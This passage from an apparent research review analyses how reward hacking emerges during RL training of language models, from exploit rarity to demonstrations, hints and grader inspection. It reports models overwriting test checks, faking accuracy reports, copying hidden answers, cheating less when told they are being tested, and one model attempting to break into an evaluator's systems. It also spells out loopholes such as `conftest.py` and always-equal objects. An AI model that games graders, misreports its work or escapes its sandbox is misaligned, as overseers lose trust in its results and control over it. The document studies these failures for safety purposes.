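| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concluded that exploits have "no rarity floor." On this view, a low starting frequency affects how fast an exploit spreads, but any exploit with a nonzero probability will eventually be amplified.

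The table supports part of this. All six words became common or were about to, including one that appeared in about one story in 640. A developer would be wrong to dismiss an exploit because it showed up only once in several hundred samples.

The starting frequencies, apparently based on 640 stories, are too imprecise to support many further conclusions. If a word turns up once in 640 stories, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. That range includes the measured rates of "copper" and "ocean", so we can't tell from the table which of the three words was rarest, let alone the shape of the curve below 1%. Prime Intellect reports that the curve flattens there, which may be true, but sampling error alone could make it appear to flatten.

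Besides rarity, the words differ in how easily they fit the story. "Copper" fits easily into a story about an enchanted forest, as the colour of the leaves or the metal of a key, but "Tuesday" is harder to include. As the model learned to use "Tuesday", the rates of nine other words it had no reward for using, including "iron" and "seven", changed by more than five percentage points. Learning "copper" changed almost nothing else. "Tuesday" may have taken longer partly because the model had to tell a different kind of story to fit it in.

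The prompt also affected how soon the exploit took off. When the 1B model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64. A 3B model showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the word more likely despite the "not". If that is right, the instruction made the exploit more frequent at the start of training, which helped RL find it sooner.

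The main difficulty with the claim is that nobody tested a truly rare word. Each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128, or about 12,800 stories. A word a thousand times rarer than "Tuesday" would have about a 2% chance of appearing even once. Prime Intellect describes words like "Tuesday" as having "effectively-zero" starting frequencies, but the 0.16% rate for "Tuesday" is high for an exploit. Before any seeding, Lyu's policy produced its 14 patterns at a combined rate about 14 times lower.

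### An ordinary word that never appeared

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) happened to run the missing test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained several models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to write useless code instead of working out the sums, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same model that Lyu used, never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole had no effect and the model learned arithmetic normally.

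"Python" is a common word, and the settings allowed 500 steps of 256 rollouts, ten times as many as Prime Intellect used. If the run went to its full length, the word's absence suggests a rate below about one in 43,000 rollouts. This is consistent with the claim that any exploit with a nonzero probability could eventually be learned, but that claim is of little use for predicting what a particular run will learn.

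*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of a rarity floor. The researchers trained very small models from scratch on 9 million invented puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, switching to the hammer is the better bet. They wrote all the training games, so they could set how often the models saw anyone make that switch, from one in 23 such decisions to one in 23,000. They then applied reinforcement learning. Switching is a good strategy, not an exploit, but the training algorithm works the same way for both.

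With the standard budget of 102,400 attempts, most runs learned to switch when one in 23 decisions in the games had been a switch. None of 90 runs learned it when the rate was one in 232 or lower. With four or eight times the budget, however, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch, so the failures under the standard budget did not establish a floor at that rate.

The researchers could predict these results from the expected number of GRPO groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, which they calculated from the starting model. Runs with about 10 expected groups learned the switch roughly one time in ten, those with 35 about half the time, and those with 80 about nine times in ten. For the larger budgets, this rule predicted 15.1 successes out of 20. It implies that a switch ten times rarer would need about ten times the budget. The figure of 35 applies only to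 this artificial world, and it changed when the researchers changed the learning rate or the optimiser.

So no level of rarity made learning impossible, but not every rare behaviour would eventually have become common. Near the threshold, runs with the same settings had opposite outcomes. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some but not all. One run that ends without an exploit is weak evidence that the next will also end without one.

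### Rare behaviours can become rarer

An exploit can also become less likely during training, so it may not be "just slow" to be found. In the puzzle world, when a run failed to learn the switch, training cut the small probability that the model had given it by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the hammer hardly ever did.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this as a general feature of GRPO. It also says that an output too rare to appear in a typical group "cannot recover", which is too strong. By the paper's own calculation, the average wait for such an output to be sampled is long but finite, and one sample is enough for recovery to begin. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested this by continuing to train models that had failed to learn the switch. Of 30 such runs, 21 then learned it, compared with 9 of 10 that started afresh, a difference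 that could easily be due to chance.

A model can abandon an exploit that it initially uses many times per step. Egashira and colleagues also rewarded three-word phrases that the starting model already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. One was "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9% of answers, and those answers were wrong more often than average. The grader accepted every answer containing the phrase, so there were about 15 rewarded uses per step at the start, far above the exposures at which Lyu's exploits began to spread rapidly. Yet the model stopped using the phrase and learned to do the sums. Correct answers earned the same reward and were already about three times as common, so their share grew faster and they displaced the phrase.

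Another phrase, "reason step by", began at 12.8% and was about as strongly associated with wrong answers. It took over completely, and the model repeated its instructions instead of solving anything. In general, rare phrases spread if they went with correct answers and died out if they went with wrong ones, while frequent phrases spread either way. Reliability also mattered, since the models that had collapsed under the original rule no longer exploited "python" when the grader accepted it only half the time.

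This is a problem for the claim that reinforcement learning will amplify any exploit with a nonzero probability. Prime Intellect's hidden words had no such competition, because using one earned extra reward however good or bad the rest of the story was.

### How the training budget reconciles the results

The simplest explanation for Lyu's unexploited controls is that the runs were too short. At its natural rate, the policy would have had an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every exploit. Extending the fitted line to that exposure puts onset after more than 10,000 steps, and the runs stopped at 300. This is a long extrapolation, and the patterns might fade before then or become more common for some other reason. The controls would look the same whether exploitation was slow or was never going to happen.

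Other policies have found similar exploits without being taught them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the experiment that prompted Lyu's study, trained a policy against R1-Distill-Verifier, one of the same judges. The judge's rewards stopped matching the correctness of the answers after about 450 steps, 1.5 times the length of Lyu's runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes another ten runs against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and became stuck there within about 170 steps. Lyu's controls therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about empty answers in general, because they cover one small policy whose natural rate of giving them happened to be very low.

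| Rewarded behaviour | Rate before training | Rollouts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 patterns, unseeded (Lyu and colleagues) | About 0.011% | 76,800 | No exploitation |
| "Tuesday" (Prime Intellect) | About 0.16%, very uncertain | About 12,800 | 47.7% of stories |
| "Python", Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (Egashira and colleagues) | Too low to appear | Up to 128,000 | Never sampled |
| Switching tools (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions | 102,400 | No run learned it |
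| The same | The same | 4 to 8 times as many | 15 of 20 runs learned it |

Exposure alone doesn't determine whether an exploit takes off. "Tuesday" began with an exposure of about 0.2 per step, a tenth of the lowest at which any first exploit took off in Lyu's main runs, yet it reached nearly half of all stories within 100 steps. The learning rate probably explains much of this. Prime Intellect's was a hundred times higher than Lyu's, so each rewarded sample likely changed the model far more, though the two set-ups are not strictly comparable. An exposure too low for an exploit to take off under one training recipe may therefore be enough under another. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the starting rate of exploitation does not determine its onset.

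Within a single recipe, if an exploit needs a certain number of rewarded samples, a run ten times longer can find exploits about ten times rarer. The small experiments here used between 13,000 and a few hundred thousand rollouts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning campaign for a 500-billion-parameter open model that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. An exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout would probably never appear in one of Lyu's runs. In a run the size of Reflection's, it would appear about 100 times if the loophole were open on every task, and about once if it were open on only 1% of tasks.

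## What changes when the model knows about the loophole?

A longer run gives a rare exploit more chances to appear. Information about the loophole can make the exploit appear after far fewer rollouts, because the model is more likely to try it in each one.

Suppose a model produces the idea for an exploit once in 100,000 rollouts, and then carries out a working version one time in ten. A run of 76,800 rollouts has about a 7% chance of containing a working exploit. Now suppose the prompt describes the exploit in every rollout, but the model usually declines to use it and carries it out in only one of every 1,000 rollouts. The same run would contain about 77 working exploits.

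A model can learn about a loophole by imitating solutions that use it, reading about it in training documents or a prompt hint, or examining the grader during an attempt. These methods have different effects, because a model can know that an exploit exists and still be unlikely to use it.

### A few cheats among thousands of solutions

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment around a number puzzle. The model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic, using all of them, to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another with the function that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by rewriting the check so that everything passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The reward depends on whether the returned check passes. The researchers separately tested whether the model had solved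 the original puzzle, so they could count exploits exactly.

The first experiment applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the check, and the other six got better at the puzzle instead. Every prompt included the checking code, an instruction to return a copy of it, and a statement that only passing the test would earn reward. Each run had at least 120,000 rollouts. So most of these models did not learn the exploit even with a visible, editable grader and a fairly large rollout budget.

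In the next set of runs, before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the returned check, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these solutions, or roughly 190, were exploits. o4-mini sometimes rewrote the check when it couldn't find an answer, without being asked to cheat.

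After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited the check. Once reinforcement learning began, several of the models that had ignored the loophole learned to use it within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up exploiting the check in 96.3% of test cases when it always chose its most likely output, and in 85.0% when it sampled normally. Qwen3-8B, which barely learned to exploit EleutherAI's problems, peaked between 80% and 90% during training.

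Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so the example exploits might not have caused this behavior. To check, the researchers removed them from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition they tried. The two data sets differed by fewer than 200 examples out of about 15,600. This is strong evidence that a few demonstrations can enable reinforcement learning to discover a loophole it would otherwise miss.

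The speed is roughly what the starting rate would suggest. If a policy copied the 1.2% share exactly, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain about three exploits, and a rewritten check almost always passes. The line Lyu and colleagues fitted to their seeded judge experiments predicts onset at about step 90. The two set-ups differ a lot, so the close match may be luck.

### How many demonstrations it takes

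The same demonstrations had little effect on some models. Llama 3.1 8B's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had seen too few exploits by fine-tuning three of them on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits.

| Model | Exploitation after reinforcement learning, 5% dose | 10% and 20% doses |
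|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 80% | About 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45% to 52% |

Exploitation started latest at the lowest dose in all three models. For Llama, the dose affected only the timing, while for the two Qwen models it also affected how common the exploit became. Since the size of the set was fixed, the mix of examples must have caused the differences between doses.

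Llama 3.2 3B exploited the check far less after training on the original data than after training on the 5% set, even though the original data contained more exploits (about 190 against 100). Khalifa and colleagues conclude that small models need a higher concentration of demonstrations. But the original data also had about 15,400 honest solutions, compared with 1,900 in the 5% set, so it probably made the model much better at the puzzle. The experiments on easy and hard problems showed that exploits gain less advantage when the policy often succeeds honestly. The dose test can't separate these two explanations, because adding exploits always meant removing honest solutions.

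Fine-tuning on a contaminated data set may leave a model less prone to an exploit than no fine-tuning at all, if most of the examples teach it to do the task. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B learned to exploit the check in about 60% of test cases, a higher rate than it reached after fine-tuning with any dose of exploit examples. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different evaluations.

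### Demonstrations can change which exploit appears

After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by removing the check, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its exploit without demonstrations, changed the target in every case and never touched the checking function.

Khalifa and colleagues published one attempt by each model to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 3B model tried three combinations, got 29, 163 and 175, and decided that 175 was the closest it could get, although 29 is much closer. It then wrote 175 into the file as the target. This looks like a confused attempt at the puzzle that happened to pass, much like the accidental `check()` function described at the start. The 7B model also failed to find an answer, but then reasoned that it could "override the test suite itself" and did so.

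These two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the demonstrations determined which exploit appeared. But that is the most likely explanation, because the exploit matches o4-mini's own cheating. If it is right, a developer can't use the exploits of a model trained without demonstrations to predict which ones a model trained on contaminated data will learn.

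The effect also spread beyond the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. A monitoring model judged which of the solutions that passed these tests were exploits. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of exploits rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4% to 41%. The models mostly hard-coded the visible answers, although their training had rewarded rewriting the check. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after imitation and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning, so for that model, rewarding one exploit seems to have made a different one more common.

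Anthropic researchers had seen something similar in 2024. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, from flattering the user to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so on rare occasions, although training had never rewarded it for this. A baseline model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never edited the code.

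Turner cited this experiment as evidence that models seldom pursue reward itself. It also shows how an exploit can become discoverable. Practice on easier exploits raised the rate of a serious one from zero in the baseline's trials to a small positive number, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior that sometimes occurs. Developers who train a model on a sequence of environments could unintentionally create a similar progression if the early environments have easy loopholes.

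### Knowledge from documents alone

Demonstrations both describe the exploit to a model and give it practice in using it. Documents can provide the description without the practice. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested both documents and hints in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

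A replication of a 2025 Anthropic study used openly available models. According to the replication, Anthropic's researchers told a model about exploits through its prompts or through invented documents, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production environments. Models that learned to exploit those tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The replication mainly studied this wider misbehaviour, which it reproduced only inconsistently, but it also compared how well different kinds of knowledge lead to an exploit.

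The environment had three loopholes. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It could end the program early with the code that signals success. Or it could add a file named `conftest.py`, which the test framework loads automatically and which can change the reported results. The researchers removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on its first try. On the hard problems that remained, a lone exploit would likely get a large advantage.

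They generated about 70,000 documents describing these exploits, including invented news articles, research papers and blog posts. They fine-tuned four models on the documents: the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its full training process, and the 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS. All four then went through ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The training prompts did not mention exploits.

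The models learned the facts in the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the fine-tuned models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. The effect on behaviour was much smaller. In tests before reinforcement learning, with no description in the prompt, the fine-tuned models exploited the grader extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

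Both Olmo models then learned to exploit the grader in each of two reinforcement learning runs, so an extremely low starting rate was enough for them. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to exploit it in either run.

The control runs closed the loopholes, so they can't show whether Olmo would have found the exploits without the documents. The zero rate in the original models makes this seem unlikely, at least within a run of this length, but a limited number of tests can't rule out a very low rate.

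The GPT-OSS models' failure is harder to explain. They knew about the exploits, and GPT-OSS models learned to exploit graders in Yudelson and Ivanov's and EleutherAI's experiments. One possible reason is that Golechha and colleagues started with GPT-OSS models that had completed all of OpenAI's training, whereas their Olmo models had only just finished pretraining. OpenAI's training may have made the models less likely to act on the documents. If so, the documents made the models more likely to think of the exploit, but the models still tried it too rarely during training to learn it.

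### Hints that come with a request not to use them

When the prompt describes an exploit, the model sees it on every attempt. Golechha and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment without the documents, in which the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. They tried three strengths of KL penalty (0, 0.005 and 0.02). All four models learned to exploit the grader under most of these settings, although one Olmo 32B run later stopped exploiting it.

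Because of a configuration mistake, the researchers trained the document-taught models with the prompts that contained hints. All four models learned to exploit the grader, including the GPT-OSS models that had failed to learn with the documents alone. The environments and loopholes were the same, so the prompt very likely made the difference.

A prompt that forbids an exploit can help training find it. The prohibition makes the model less likely to act on the idea, but describing the exploit makes the idea much more likely to come up, and the second effect can easily be larger. The grader also doesn't enforce the prohibition, so if one rollout ignores it and passes, the update makes ignoring it more likely. Prime Intellect's instruction not to write about metals, which brought the hidden word "silver" forward, may have worked in a similar way.

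The prompt's wording still affects how soon the model learns to exploit the grader. Olmo 7B learned to do so under all six prompts the researchers compared, including those that asked it not to, and it learned soonest when the prompt encouraged it. For Olmo 32B, detailed descriptions of the exploit in plain English worked more consistently than subtle hints or complete code.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives an idea of how much prohibiting cheating can reduce it in models that have finished training. The study gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. With a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate was 8.5%. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The cheating that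 remained shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure.

A fourfold reduction is useful in deployment, but it would help much less during training. At 8.5%, a batch of 256 rollouts would still contain about 22 attempts to cheat. By the 1/p rule, a starting rate four times lower means the sharp rise takes four times as long to arrive, so the exploit still spreads unless the run ends first.

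### Seeing another agent cheat

Models that work in teams can also get demonstrations from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied about 20,000 agents, built on six frontier models, as they worked on tasks with a shared record of submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although these agents rarely cheated when working alone.

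Most agents still copied a cheat when Vaid changed only its label from accepted to rejected. Cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

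No weights changed in these experiments, so they show how context affects a model's propensity to use an exploit, not how training strengthens it. But they suggest a problem for reinforcement learning when agents can read each other's work. If one agent in a thousand finds an exploit and posts it to a shared record, many others may copy it within the same training step, before any update has reinforced it. Penalising the first cheat would not prevent this alone, because other agents could still read about the exploit, though the grader would also penalise any copies it caught.

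### Working out the loophole during an attempt

All these routes depend on someone, or some earlier model, having already found the exploit, but a capable model can also work it out for itself. The best examples come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), in which models use a command line and a Python interpreter to do tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The instructions don't mention cheating or evaluation, and the shortcuts are of a kind that ordinary test set-ups often leave open.

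One task requires a five-stage machine learning pipeline that ends with a trained model and a report of its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, opened the script that checked submissions and found that it looked for certain numbers in the report and a file with the right name, but never loaded the trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The submission passed the checks that the model could see, and failed only when the benchmark recalculated the results outside the sandbox.

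In another task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50 MB log. It listed the files in the task folder, noticed a metadata folder that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the finished answers from a file inside. This took two tool calls instead of the eight or so needed for an honest solution.

Neither exploit needed a lucky string or a previous reward. Programmers normally read nearby files, and once the model has read the checking script, it can easily infer how to fake a report. This is close to Christiano's argument that a policy able to predict what will score well needs no special exploration.

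The sampling limit still applies to such exploits, but the model's knowledge of the specific grader no longer has to come from its weights. If a developer writes a grader with a new flaw that no human text describes, a capable model may still exploit it on the first attempt. The protection pretraining provides then depends on whether the model can see enough of the grader and reason about it, rather than on how unusual the flaw is.

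A model that can read the checker doesn't always learn to exploit it. All eight models in Countdown-Code had the checking function in their prompts, but most never learned to exploit it without demonstrations. Those models were small, and they could also learn to solve the puzzle honestly.

Models don't always write out such reasoning. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, often about saving time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that models often cheated on cybersecurity tasks without discussing it in their written reasoning. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted an exploit. Training may have turned the exploit into a habit that the model no longer needed to reason through, or the model may have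 had reasons it didn't write down.

AISI also describes an attempt that went well beyond reading a script. One of its tests was misconfigured and had no solution. The model under test put together a long plan that no one had described to it. It wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

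### What the DeepSeek comparison can show

Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 received mainly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero exploited 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). These intervals imply about 275 scored attempts per model, or about two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. The gap is too large to be chance, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families.

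The two models share their pretraining, so the difference must come from their later training, but the specific cause is unclear. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded R1-Zero for exploiting flawed graders, or it may have taught the model to reason at length and so notice more flaws. Or V3's fine-tuning may have suppressed exploits that R1-Zero would have tried anyway. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational and doesn't treat it as a clean test of reinforcement learning.

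The comparison also measures how finished models behave on unfamiliar tasks, so it doesn't show how R1-Zero came to behave this way. It better indicates what further training on similar tasks would do. At the measured rates, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain about 36 exploits from R1-Zero and one or two from V3. Even V3's rate is higher than the rate of Qwen3-4B's exploit before it spread. Both DeepSeek models would therefore probably sample exploits early, and the difference between them would mostly affect how quickly the exploits spread.

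### Why capable models can have low rates

A model that is better at its work is usually also better at exploiting graders, because both require many of the same skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, predicting what a test will accept and carrying out a long plan without mistakes. Training a model to do its work honestly therefore also makes it more able to exploit a loophole, even if no exploit ever earns reward.

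How the model uses that ability depends on factors such as which behaviour earlier training rewarded, which exploits developers caught and penalised, and how hard the task is to solve honestly. Thaman's results show that a model's ability to exploit a loophole can differ greatly from its propensity to do so. The harder versions of the tasks had the same loopholes, but a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

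| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks. Opus very likely could have found a metadata folder and understood a checking script. Exploit rates rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models in the benchmark. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing individually, but the overall pattern is clear. A model's propensity to exploit a given loophole can therefore change with the task.

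A measured rate of zero is also weaker evidence about exploration than it seems, because with this many attempts, the Claude models in Thaman's results could still have true rates of up to 1.3%, about 14 times the rate from which Qwen3-4B's exploit grew.

Current models vary even more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the same scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

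Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The definition of cheating is also broad. It includes tampering with a scorer, but also a case where an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. The spread between models is still far too wide to be noise. It also doesn't follow capability in any simple way, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a newer model from the same developer.

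AISI reached a similar conclusion from its cybersecurity tests. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to details of each developer's training. It also warns that more capable models may find more damaging and less detectable ways to cheat, even if they don't cheat more often.

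Even the lowest of these rates is high for exploration. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is about nine times Qwen3-4B's starting rate, although Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat and many training tasks may not. If a developer trained such a model on tasks like these with a grader that missed the cheating, the first rewarded exploit would probably appear within a step or two. A model that rarely cheats is safer to use, but its low rate gives little protection if training leaves a loophole open for hundreds of steps.

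Tests may also underestimate how often a model would cheat elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On some other tasks, Fable 5.2 at first appeared not to have cheated because its description of its solution didn't match its code.

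If this result holds up, a model's propensity to exploit the loophole in a public test may differ several-fold from its propensity in training. Reinforcement learning samples the model's behaviour on the training prompts, which may look more or less like a test than the evaluator's prompts did. The relevant starting rate is therefore how often the model exploits the loophole on the training prompts, with the same tools and view of the grader that the policy will have.

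## Does stronger exploration find more exploits?

A hint makes an exploit more likely in each rollout. A developer can also change the search by sampling more rollouts, reordering the prompts or rewarding varied output. Developers usually do this to help a policy find better solutions, but a wider search may also find more exploits.

### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

An agent that starts from random actions has no human text to steer it towards or away from an exploit, so it can find one only by searching. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The agents received no reward for touching the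 boxes or ramps.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the shelters, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the strategies to stop developing there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers found a flaw in the physics. An agent could push itself along without touching the ground, and if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. So the seekers climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the shelter.

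That is about 5,000 times as many games as there were rollouts in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, but other factors also widened the search. The hiders locked the ramps away, which closed off the seekers' easier route and gave them a reason to try others. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers randomised the layouts less, and training never converged when they cut the amount of play behind each update to a quarter or an eighth of the usual amount.

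Box surfing is a mild exploit, because the seekers still had to find the hiders. Other flaws let agents avoid the game altogether. The trade site Packt Hub reports that when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.

Baker and colleagues also replaced the hide-and-seek reward with a novelty reward, which the agent earned by reaching rarely visited situations. The agent moved the boxes a lot when they defined a situation only by where the boxes were, but much less when they used a fuller description that included rotation and speed, because it could then find novelty without doing anything interesting. A novelty reward therefore widens the search only in the ways that the developer's measure of novelty favors.

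### Rollouts, prompt order and the timing of hacking

The broadest evidence on search in language models comes from Deng and colleagues, whose 325 training runs produced over 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite `run_tests()`, as in the experiments described earlier. In the other 20, the prompt asked for the most minimalist code that would pass the examples shown, and passing those examples earned full reward. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

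Hacking could take over earlier when training used more rollouts per prompt. The default was 16, and the other settings tested were 32 and 64. We would expect this if sampling limits which exploits the policy discovers. But a step with 64 rollouts per prompt contains four times as many samples as usual, so an earlier onset in steps doesn't show that the policy found or learned the exploit from fewer samples overall.

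Putting easy problems first, which developers often do because it helps a model learn, also made exploitation start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when there are then few honest solutions to reinforce instead of the exploit. This fits the earlier finding that exploits spread more readily on problems the policy can't solve.

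Exposure predicted which exploit came first within one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, but a higher starting rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. Comparing different runs is harder because their policies and training settings differ, and even repeated runs with identical settings reached onset at quite different times.

In the runs with visible examples, many early rollouts were ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples. Plainly hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet they eventually dominated. So anyone who had predicted the final behaviour from the most common kind of undeserved success before training would have been wrong.

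### How SimHack predicts onset

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict when hacking starts without doing the full training run. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or neither. The starting probabilities for the overwriting loophole come from 1,024 rollouts per problem.

At each simulated step, SimHack picks problems in the planned order, draws outcomes at random from the current probabilities and converts the rewards into advantages much as GRPO does. It then updates every problem, including those outside the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

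Δ(t + 1) = Δ(t) + η[A Δ(t) + b]

Here Δ is how far training has moved the log-odds of a correct solution or a hack from their starting values, and η is the learning rate. The term A strengthens or weakens existing changes, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch. A rewarded hack on one problem can, through b, make hacks more likely on another problem where the policy has not yet tried one.

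The researchers fitted A and b to ten runs of the 0.6B model, then predicted onset for eight training recipes on the 4B model. They compared the median onset in 100 simulations of each recipe with the median in real runs. As a baseline, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict another five.

| Recipe | SimHack's error | Error when predicting from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
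| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

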